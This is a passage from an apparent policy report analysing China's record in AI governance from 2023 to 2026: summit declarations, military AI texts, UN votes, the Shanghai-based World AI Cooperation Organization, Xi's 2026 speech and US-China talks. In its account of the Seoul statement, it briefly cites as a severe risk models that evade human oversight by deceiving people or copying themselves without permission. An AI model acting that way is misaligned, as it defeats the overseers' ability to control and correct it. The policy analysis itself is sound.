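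The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) went further than the Bletchley Declaration in describing what a dangerous model could do. It said severe risks could come from a model that gave meaningful help to non-state actors trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or from one that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

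The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without added safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. They recognised a role for governments in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their own countries. This changed nothing at home for Rwanda or Chile, which had no frontier developers, but for China it would have meant encouraging outsiders to examine the models of its leading companies.

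China gave no public reason for staying out. It may have done so because the ministers wanted to cooperate through national AI safety institutes and China did not yet have one, though neither did several countries that signed. Beijing may also have disliked a process in which US allies had agreed the main declaration before the wider meeting began. Despite the refusal, a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, was one of 16 that made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul, and a Chinese scientist sat on the advisory panel for the international scientific report on AI safety that the summits had commissioned.

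Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2025), reported that China and around 60 other countries signed a statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that AI should be inclusive, open, ethical and safe. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Zhang Guoqing, a Chinese vice premier, told the summit that China was willing to work with others to safeguard security and share the benefits of AI.

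The Paris statement praised the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but the only risk it promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity". It did not mention the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul. Britain complained that the statement did not deal adequately with national security or offer enough practical clarity on global governance. China's signature in Paris is weak evidence of its view of catastrophic risk, because the statement contained almost nothing on the subject.

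China endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration of February 2026, along with 86 other countries, including the United States and Russia, and two international organisations (AI Impact Summit, 2026). The declaration is mostly about access to AI, skills, science and energy use. On danger, it notes only that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important, and it recommends "industry-led voluntary measures".

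Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the declaration the summit's main achievement and said the week produced few binding commitments. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* noted that the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year and reported that one participant described the Chinese presence as "almost nonexistent".

The summits focused less on severe risk after Seoul because the later hosts, France and India, chose to emphasise opportunity and access. China did not cause this change, but it has accepted the vaguer agenda and made no visible effort to bring back the older one.

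### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on military AI, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in February 2023. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) said that participants had agreed to put responsible military use of AI higher on the political agenda and that a global commission would study the subject.

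China joined this call. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counted 57 participating states, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) mistakenly reports that China stayed out in 2023 as well as in 2024. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* called the text "modest" and reported criticism that it failed to address AI-guided drones. China recommended at the time that governments work through the United Nations.

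In November 2023 the United States gathered support for a political declaration on military AI. Amber Wang, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, reported that China had not joined, and that analysts thought it was more interested in multilateral discussion than in agreeing to limit its military options. The declaration came less than two weeks after the Bletchley summit, so Chinese officials evidently treated a shared text on civilian models differently from an American one on weapons.

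The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, adopted a "Blueprint for Action". About 60 countries endorsed it, but China did not, Joyce Lee of Reuters reported. The Blueprint was more specific than the call from The Hague. According to Reuters, it covered the need to keep AI from being used to spread weapons of mass destruction, including to terrorists, and the importance of human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

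The next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered a question about the summit by repeating the common security formula, citing the GAIGI and saying that other participants had recognised China's principles (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). She did not explain why China had withheld its support.

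The Chinese delegate's speech in Seoul makes the refusal harder to understand. According to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), Ma Shengkun of the foreign ministry's arms control department asked major powers to be prudent, avoid miscalculation and prevent an arms race. He also recommended risk assessments and training for personnel. The Blueprint, reproduced in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), also warns of arms races and miscalculation and calls for training and measures to reduce risk. It includes much of the human control that China had demanded in its 2021 position paper on military AI.

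China may have objected to some passages in the Blueprint. One acknowledges the American political declaration that China had declined to join. Another calls for "robust control and security measures" to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI. The Blueprint adds that such measures should not undermine fair access to civilian AI, but a Chinese official could still read the sentence as a justification for export controls.

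The third passage China may have objected to concerns nuclear weapons. It calls for human involvement in everything critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use them. That would cover the radars, satellites and software used to warn leaders of an attack, as well as the order to fire. Two months later, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a narrower commitment. China evidently did not object to human control in principle, but it may have objected to the passage's broader scope.

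By the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States had withdrawn its support too. Dawn reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the outcome document, "Pathways to Action". The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, still without China or the United States. According to the Singapore research school RSIS (2026), this was the first REAIM document that neither country supported.

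Of these texts, REAIM (2026) comes closest to addressing worries about losing control of AI. It lists "miscalculation, bias, loss of control or escalation" among the risks, and it warns that advances in AI, possibly including artificial superintelligence, may outpace methods for checking that systems are reliable. It asks governments to keep records of how military AI behaves and to report incidents. It also suggests voluntary steps between states, such as facility visits and arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

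Those steps would benefit a government that feared an accidental war, and the document suggested visits only where they were feasible and consistent with national security. China's refusal is therefore evidence against the shared-risk reading, at least for its own armed forces. The American refusal weakens that evidence somewhat, because a Chinese general would be reluctant to open a facility to visitors if China's strongest rival had promised nothing in return.

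### Votes on military AI in the General Assembly

China has long said that the United Nations is the right place to discuss AI governance. China's votes in the General Assembly are a test of whether it means this, because it can support a resolution there without endorsing a process run by US allies.

On 1 December 2025 the Assembly voted on a resolution about military AI and international security. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started REAIM, had also promoted the subject at the UN. According to the United Nations, 167 states voted in favour, 5 voted against (Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and 5 abstained. The UN did not list China among the states that opposed or abstained, which suggests that China voted in favour, although it may have missed the vote.

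The resolution did little more than arrange informal exchanges in Geneva where states could share their views. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, described the June 2026 exchange, the first of these, as the first meeting of its kind under UN auspices. The United States objected even to this limited step, and its delegation warned that the resolution could lead towards a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

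The same day, the UN General Assembly passed *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution concerns AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, which are the networks that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. It calls for human control and oversight of these systems for as long as nuclear weapons exist.

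RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reported that China, India and Pakistan abstained on the resolution, while Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. None of the nine states that have nuclear weapons supported it. China's position was milder than that of the six that voted against, but it still refused to endorse, at the UN, a principle that Chinese diplomats had been promoting for years.

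The resolution's scope likely explains the abstention. Xi's agreement with Biden covered the decision to use nuclear weapons, and abstaining leaves China free to use AI in early warning or communications. Because China has a smaller arsenal than the United States, it has a strong interest in knowing quickly whether an attack has begun. China may also have been unwilling to accept rules on nuclear systems from states without nuclear weapons. Either motive would show a limit to how much China will restrict its own military to reduce a shared danger.

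China's record on autonomous weapons is less clear. China abstained in 2023, when the Assembly first voted on a resolution about them. Russia voted no and complained that the text sought to undermine the weapons convention under which governments already discussed the matter, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). In *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, Podar (2024) reported 152 votes in favour in 2023 and 166 in 2024.

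The UN General Assembly passed the 2025 version, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The UN library's entry for it lists both China and Russia as additional sponsors. This may be a cataloguing mistake, given Russia's earlier opposition, so it is weak evidence that China has changed its position. If China did sponsor the resolution, that would be a significant change. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, noted that the resolution cites the Secretary-General's call to negotiate a binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. China proposed the same division in 2022, but defined the weapons to be banned very narrowly.

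### Civil AI at the United Nations

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, one led by the United States and one by China. The American resolution, adopted without a vote in March, was about using "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. More than 120 countries, including China, sponsored it. It asked governments and companies not to use AI systems that they could not operate in line with human rights law.

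China led the second resolution, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July. Capacity-building means helping a country acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use a technology and make rules for it. In the resolution, the Assembly asks richer countries to support poorer ones through training, shared knowledge and technical help, and gives the United Nations a central role. More than 140 countries sponsored the resolution, and the United States supported it.

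The Chinese resolution also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. This is a softer version of the GAIGI's objection to technological monopolies and coercive measures. The wording was mild enough for the United States to accept even while restricting chip sales to China. Chinese diplomats can cite it against export controls, but it does not oblige any country to lift them.

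Neither resolution names a catastrophic risk or covers military uses, and both treat safety mainly as a condition for people to trust AI and benefit from it. American diplomats made the same choice when they led the drafting of the US resolution, so it would be unfair to read this as a sign of Chinese indifference alone. The United States stressed human rights in its resolution, while China chose to stress development, the subject that mattered most to the developing countries whose support it wanted.

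The UN's two new AI bodies are a better test of China's interest in AI risk. In September 2024, member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology, to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details, and the General Assembly adopted the terms by consensus in August 2025. China had endorsed both bodies in its AI action plan in July 2025.

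The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals. They assess evidence about AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and publish a yearly summary that can inform policy but not prescribe it. No country can have more than two members, and two are Chinese. When the UN General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 states, including China, voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

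The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. Its subjects include safety, capacity-building, human rights and open-source software. Its chairs can produce a summary, but the Dialogue cannot make rules.

China's support for the panel slightly supports the shared-risk reading, because an independent panel could conclude that Chinese models are dangerous and Beijing could not simply delete the finding. But the panel has no right to enter a laboratory or test a model that a company withholds. Its mandate also excludes military uses of AI, the subject on which China has been least willing to accept other countries' wording. Supporting the panel required much less of China than accepting the external evaluations that ministers endorsed in Seoul would have.

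### Digital sovereignty

In July 2026 China also issued a position paper on cyber governance, which is based on the idea of digital sovereignty. China uses this term to mean that each state has authority over the networks, data and digital services within its borders and may choose its own rules for them. European politicians usually use it to mean relying less on American and Chinese suppliers.

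The idea extends the GSI's commitment to non-interference to technology. It has obvious appeal for small countries that depend on foreign AI companies and want them to obey local laws. Governments can also use it to justify censorship, by treating foreign criticism of what they allow on their networks as interference.

Digital sovereignty is less useful for dealing with catastrophic AI risk. If a model trained in one country helps someone release a virus in another, the victims need to know what duties the first country already had to them. A government could exercise its sovereignty by accepting duties to its neighbours, as states do when they sign arms control treaties, but it can also cite sovereignty or non-interference to refuse inspections.

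### The pattern

| Text | Venue | China's position | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, 2023 | REAIM, The Hague | Endorsed | General call for responsible use |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Britain | Signed | Named: "catastrophic" harm, misuse, loss of control |
| Autonomous weapons resolution, 2023 | General Assembly | Abstained | Humanitarian and security concerns |
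| US-led resolution on civilian AI, March 2024 | General Assembly | Co-sponsored | Not named |
| Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Attended, did not sign | Named: chemical and biological weapons, evading oversight |
| Capacity-building resolution, July 2024 | General Assembly | Led | Not named |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | REAIM, Seoul | Attended, did not endorse | Named: weapons of mass destruction, nuclear use |
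| Paris statement, 2025 | AI Action Summit | Signed | Not named |
| Scientific panel and dialogue, August 2025 | General Assembly | Joined consensus | Risks in general |
| Military AI resolution, December 2025 | General Assembly | Neither opposed nor abstained | Peace and security in general |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | General Assembly | Abstained | Named: AI in nuclear systems |
| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | REAIM, A Coruña | Did not endorse | Named: loss of control, escalation |
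| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Endorsed | "Potential security aspects" |

China has joined broad texts wherever governments produced them, but has stayed out of most that named a severe danger. The main exception is the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed even though it uses the word "catastrophic", so naming a danger cannot be the only obstacle. Unlike the texts that China declined, Bletchley asked little of governments afterwards. The ministers in Seoul wanted thresholds and outside evaluations, and the later REAIM documents covered the conduct of armed forces.

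The host country explains less about which texts China supports. China joined texts at summits in Britain, France and the Netherlands, all of them US allies. UN sponsorship does not guarantee its support either, since China abstained in a vote on nuclear command even though it has always wanted such matters settled at the UN.

American policy has changed more than China's over the same period. The United States signed the specific texts of 2023 and 2024, then refused to sign the Paris statement and the A Coruña document, and rejected even informal talks at the UN. By late 2025 China was the more cooperative of the two in the General Assembly, largely because the United States had changed its position, and China had not accepted any new limit on its own AI.

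## The World AI Cooperation Organization founded in July 2026

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), hosts it in Shanghai and was the first country to ratify its founding treaty. At the AI summits, by contrast, China had to respond to other governments' drafts.

### From proposal to treaty

Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. He warned that a few countries and companies could end up controlling AI, and he complained of a chip shortage. He also said that people had yet to agree on how to balance development and security. Chinese state media have mostly presented the plan as help for poorer countries. In June 2026, CGTN described it as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the "digital and intelligent divide".

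Xi took up the proposal on 1 November 2025 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the preparations from then until a government press conference on 17 June 2026, where officials invited all parties to join. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country had formally announced its membership before the signing.

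On 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened, representatives of 29 countries signed the treaty in Shanghai. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the other signatories. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also attended. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

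According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The total had reached 38 by August and was unchanged in November. The table lists 24 of the members.

| Region | Members |
|---|---|
| Former Soviet states | Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
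| Rest of Asia | Brunei, China, Indonesia, Iran, Laos, Pakistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | Cameroon, Ethiopia, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Venezuela |
| Rest of Europe | Serbia |

Most of the remaining members are African or Asian. No EU country signed at the ceremony, and neither did Britain or the United States. Accounts of the ceremony do not mention India, Japan or South Korea. WAICO therefore lacks the United States, whose companies build the strongest AI models, and China is the only member whose companies come close.

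China's legislature voted to ratify the treaty on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement* (2026)). Russia's government published its acceptance on 18 November, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

Xi announced on 17 July that WAICO "has come into being". The announcement was early, at least in law, because a treaty organisation normally starts to exist only once enough states have ratified its founding treaty. In November, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun still referred to the "preparatory process" and to turning WAICO into a working body, according to Xinhua.

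### The founding agreement

The full text of the agreement does not appear to be public, so outsiders have to rely on summaries. The Chinese legislature's ratification decision, which Xinhua published, is a single sentence that gives the treaty's title and the date and place China signed it.

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement makes WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its members are to promote cooperation and global governance and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", though the ministry mentioned no particular danger.

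The most detailed summary is *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body through which former Soviet states coordinate their communications policies. It lists WAICO's objectives as wider cooperation, better access to AI technology and services, and "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI. The main functions it lists are harmonising technical standards, making different AI systems work together, and supporting open-source software.

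None of these functions is specifically about safety, although standards could be. Members might agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities or what a developer must report after an accident, but they might equally work on data formats. The published summaries do not mention testing models, inspecting developers or collecting incident reports. China had already proposed a testing system based on risk levels in the GAIGI, and sharing information about threats in its 2025 action plan. Either the negotiators left these proposals out, or nobody thought they were important enough to publicize.

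The summaries also omit WAICO's organs, voting rules, budget and the number of ratifications the treaty needs to enter into force. These provisions will largely determine how much control China has. Under a consensus rule, China could block any safety standard that its companies disliked, but any other member, including Laos, could also block standards. The other 37 members could in principle impose such a standard on China if decisions were made by majority vote. China will have influence under either rule if it pays most of the costs.

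The Russian decision suggests that one missing provision names China as the depositary, the party that keeps a treaty's official records. Moscow told its foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government that it had accepted the treaty. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for many multilateral treaties. A depositary has little power, but the arrangement is one more sign that WAICO's founders built it outside the United Nations.

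### Outside the United Nations

In the GAIGI, China supported discussions within the UN framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI. The institution it later built, WAICO, is independent of the United Nations. China has never withdrawn the earlier recommendation, and it sent the GAIGI to a UN commission again for a meeting on 17 November 2025, sixteen days after Xi promoted WAICO in South Korea.

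Chinese officials have not explained the change of venue. The limits of what the United Nations could offer may have been part of the reason. A month after Li's proposal, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance, neither of which can make rules. A government that wanted a permanent UN body to work on standards would have had to negotiate with the United States, which later opposed even informal UN talks on military AI. China could also lead a new organisation more easily than it could lead the United Nations.

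At the conference on 17 July, Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the GAIGI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and did not treat it as a competitor. The description fits WAICO's subject matter, since in the GAIGI China had also asked for common standards, open-source technology and help for developing countries, but it fits the venue badly. Guterres was also a guest of the second-largest contributor to the UN budget and was unlikely to criticise his hosts' new organisation at its launch.

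He added that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and that every nation needs a seat at the table. Chinese officials can cite this remark against Washington, but it also supports leaving AI governance to the United Nations, which has 193 members to WAICO's 38.

China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which summarised a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, described the founding less diplomatically as "a push to shape global technology governance outside the United Nations system". Van Oudenaren had made much the same objection to the GSI three years earlier.

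WAICO's independence from the United Nations need not make the two rivals. Governments founded the International Organization for Migration outside the UN in 1951, and it joined the UN system in 2016. WAICO could likewise carry out projects while the UN's panel and dialogue handle evidence and debate. Conflict is more likely over technical standards, because the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, already writes standards for AI. If WAICO's members use it to agree on positions that they then argue for in the ITU, it will work as a caucus. If they write competing standards instead, the UN will lose some of its influence to the Shanghai-based organization.

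### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

In 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time. Xinhua published his speech in Chinese as *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (Xi, 2026) and in English as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026). The two versions differ in places.

Xi made four observations, about innovation, risk, relations between civilisations, and global governance. These are the subjects of his four global initiatives, in the order he launched them, although he did not name any of the initiatives. The observation about risk therefore corresponds to the GSI in both position and content.

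He began it by asking governments to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks", meaning risks in the technology itself and risks from its use. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". He then asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others".

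The last phrase restates the principle of indivisible security, which China had left out of the GAIGI. With it, Xi recast as advice on AI policy China's older argument that export controls make other countries less secure. He also raised the complaint while discussing risks, alongside misuse and loss of human control, as if all three were part of one problem that governments should tackle together.

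The same principle applies to cases Xi did not mention. A government also puts its own security above other countries' if it rushes an unsafe model into military service for fear of falling behind, or if it conceals a laboratory accident. China's rare earth rules of October 2025 can be criticized on the same grounds.

Xi also did not specify, in either version of the speech, who would receive the early warnings. Each country could build a system for its own use, or governments could agree to warn one another. The second arrangement would put indivisible security into practice, because China would have to tell other governments when a Chinese model had gone wrong.

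Xi did not make safety cooperation conditional on an end to export controls. In Chinese he joined the two requests with *tongshi*, "at the same time". (The official translation, "in the meantime", could suggest to an English reader that the second request is temporary.) Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration had come closer to stating a condition in 2023. Still, the pairing means a government that agrees with Xi about human control cannot endorse the whole passage without also endorsing his complaint about national security, so American officials are unlikely to endorse it.

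### Loss of control in Chinese and English

Near the end of the speech, Xi returned to the danger, saying in the Chinese text that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve measures to guard against *shikong*, "loss of control". The English translation appears to keep the term, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's memo on China quotes it as measures "to forestall loss of control".

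Xi's statement goes further than the GAIGI, which asked developers to keep AI under human control but did not discuss what would happen if they failed. Xi named that failure and linked the urgency of preventing it to the speed of technical progress. He is China's most powerful official, and he was speaking in front of foreign leaders. The speech passes the test of naming a catastrophic danger, which is the easiest of the tests for telling the two readings apart.

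It passes with a qualification, because *shikong* ("loss of control") is an everyday word that Chinese writers also use for a skidding car, a crowd or an epidemic. Xi did not specify who might lose control of what. He could have meant a model that escapes its operators, or social effects that spread faster than officials can regulate them. His earlier sentence about human control makes the first meaning more likely. But in the clause just before *shikong*, he wanted governments to calibrate regulation more precisely as AI speeds up, which can be a warning against too much regulation as well as too little.

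Xi wanted precautions to keep up with AI and did not suggest slowing the technology down. He compared AI in China to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Zhang Jun had used the image of a wild horse that might bolt in his 2023 Security Council speech.

The translators changed the balance more in other passages.

| Literal sense of the Chinese | Official English | Effect |
|---|---|---|
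| China gives equal weight to development and *anquan* | China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" | The equal weight disappears |
| AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable | "safe, secure and controllable" | Two words for *anquan*, none for "reliable" |
| Promote the building of warning and response systems | "put in place" such systems | Firmer in English |
| Make real use of the UN's important role | "recognize the important role of the United Nations" | Weaker in English |

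The first row matters most. In Chinese, Xi repeated the standard position, also found in the GAIGI, that development and security are equally important. The English version makes it seem that he put safety first. The translators probably had no single purpose, since they also played down the United Nations, even though the foreign audience would have liked to hear about it. But the English sentence is not evidence that China puts safety ahead of growth, because Xi did not say it.

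The speech also does not explain how its first two observations fit together. Xi encouraged open-source AI without any condition, then asked governments to prevent malicious use. He dropped a qualification from China's action plan of the year before, which had supported open access only to "non-sensitive" technology.

### The pledges

Xi made three promises to developing countries:

- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years
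- International centres for applying AI, set up with six groups: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS
- An AI weather-warning system, MAZU, for use in 30 countries

All three are about using AI. None of them funds model testing, research on how to control models, or accident reporting. The only early-warning system Xi promised is for the weather. A few hours' notice of a storm or flood can save many lives, and for most WAICO members such a system is probably more useful at present than a discussion of frontier models.

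The training is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or fewer than ten for each developing country if China divides them evenly. In the GSI concept paper, China had promised security professionals the same number of places over the same period. The courses could help with safety if they taught officials how to assess a model before a hospital or an electricity company bought it, but Xi did not describe their content or mention a budget.

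He announced the promises on China's behalf, not WAICO's, so Beijing will presumably choose the trainees and the 30 countries, whatever voting rules WAICO adopts. Beijing's plans for WAICO have the same emphasis. Guo said in November that the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, and on letting all countries share in AI's opportunities and benefits. In Xinhua's account of his answer, he did not mention loss of control.

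The needs of poorer members explain much of this emphasis, but not why China, which has advanced laboratories, has announced no safety work for WAICO. China could have offered, for instance, to report serious accidents at Chinese companies to the other members. This would have cost far less than weather systems for 30 countries, but it would have exposed those companies to foreign scrutiny.

### Whether WAICO is a bloc

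WAICO does not appear to be the kind of "exclusive group" that China condemns, though critics who define blocs more broadly could call China inconsistent for founding it without the United States. The technology blocs that China objects to restrict outsiders' access, and nothing known about WAICO suggests that it does the same. Chinese officials have repeatedly invited other countries to join, have let late signatories count as founding members, and have not threatened to withhold anything from countries that stay out.

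The membership leans politically towards Beijing. At least five of the public GSI supporters that Ekman named in 2023 have joined: Russia, Iran, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Cuba. Russia, Iran and Cuba are under heavy US sanctions, which gives them their own reasons to oppose unilateral coercive measures.

Other members have also joined AI initiatives backed by the US and its allies. Brazil and Indonesia signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Indonesia also signed the Seoul ministerial statement on severe AI risks, which China did not sign. Brazil and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which is hosted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Vietnam joined WAICO despite its long dispute with China over islands in the South China Sea. WAICO has less overlap with Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, and none of the 24 members in the table is among its seven founders.

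American policy may push some of these countries closer to China. Brazil and Indonesia are among the five countries covered by the chip licence requirement that the United States introduced in November 2026. The United States does not seem to have chosen them for joining WAICO, since Singapore is also on the list. But Chinese diplomats who warn of technological exclusion can now cite two large WAICO members that have experienced some of it.

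Members say they mostly want access and influence. *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, gave the purpose as cooperation in high technology and the prevention of digital inequality, which a race to develop AI could make worse. The RCC hoped for rules that respect the interests of countries still building up their digital capacity. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI's future. These remarks contain no hostility to the United States and little fear of runaway AI, but they are weak evidence of what members want, because leaders rarely speak more bluntly at a ceremony.

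The signatories' job titles suggest similar priorities. Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister is also its minister for AI and digital development, Togo sent its minister of digital transformation, and Brazil's representative is responsible for public services. These officials want AI systems that work in tax offices and clinics, and Chinese companies would like to supply them.

WAICO could still become something closer to a technology bloc through its work on standards. If Chinese engineers wrote most of the standards and members bought only AI that met them, American and European suppliers would be at a disadvantage even without a ban. Support for open-source software works against this, because anyone can download and adapt an open model, including companies in countries outside WAICO. That support also suits China commercially. People had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion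 times by July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026).

The United States is not a member of WAICO, which limits what the organisation could do about catastrophic AI risk but also makes it a useful test of China's intentions. Most of the companies that build the most capable models are American or Chinese. If WAICO adopted a rule on testing such models or reporting their failures, it would at first constrain Chinese developers almost alone. Few governments would accept that disadvantage just for appearances, so China's support for such a rule would suggest that it takes the risk seriously.

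## AI risk talks between China and the United States, 2024 to 2026

The United States does not belong to WAICO, so China can discuss the most powerful American models only in direct talks with Washington. These talks are the hardest test of China's interest in AI safety because China could refuse to discuss safety until Washington lifts its chip controls, which China condemns.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

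Xi and President Biden agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department, led the Chinese one, which also included officials from the science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration. Beijing chose a specialist in relations with America to lead its delegation rather than a technical official, which suggests that it saw the talks partly as a way to manage those relations.

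Each government published its own account. The White House said the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and that American officials had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". China said it had stated its firm opposition to American restrictions on its AI industry. It also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance and hoped for a framework and standards based on broad consensus, wording close to that of the GAIGI. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

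American officials said before the meeting that they would not negotiate over technology restrictions. On the day of the meeting, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips. China complained about the restrictions but attended.

The one clear follow-up to the talks came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence in developing military AI. Both governments included the nuclear commitment in their accounts of the meeting, so it is better documented than most of what American officials have since attributed to Xi.

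The commitment covers the order to fire but not early-warning systems, and neither government offered a way to check compliance. Xi probably gave up little by making the promise, because he insists on the party's absolute command of the army and so is unlikely to let a machine make his most important military decision. Still, China had not joined the United States in such a statement before, and both countries face the danger of a false alarm starting a nuclear war.

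Xi also raised the chip controls in Lima. According to the Chinese account, he said that "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for tight controls on a narrow range of technology, was not how a major country should behave. He did not make the nuclear statement conditional on the removal of the controls. When Washington tightened them about two weeks later, China retaliated with an export ban but did not withdraw the statement.

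China has, however, used other security talks with the United States as leverage. In July 2024 it halted consultations on nuclear arms control, though the dispute was over American arms sales to Taiwan rather than chips.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 for the first of his meetings with Xi that year. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two delegations planned a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models. Rival governments can easily share this aim because it restrains criminals and terrorists without restricting either country's military.

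Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC during the visit that keeping the American lead in AI was "of utmost importance", and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead.

The two governments also agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials said such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could expect to learn much the same about American laboratories, so either government might value the talks for intelligence even if it cared little about safety.

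Outside assessments varied. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) considered the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising. DigiChina, a forum of specialists run from Stanford University, treated the promise of the new channels as uncertain in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that China's wider aims were to extend the trade truce, gain time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. AI talks could serve those aims simply by keeping relations calm.

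### Preparing the Washington summit

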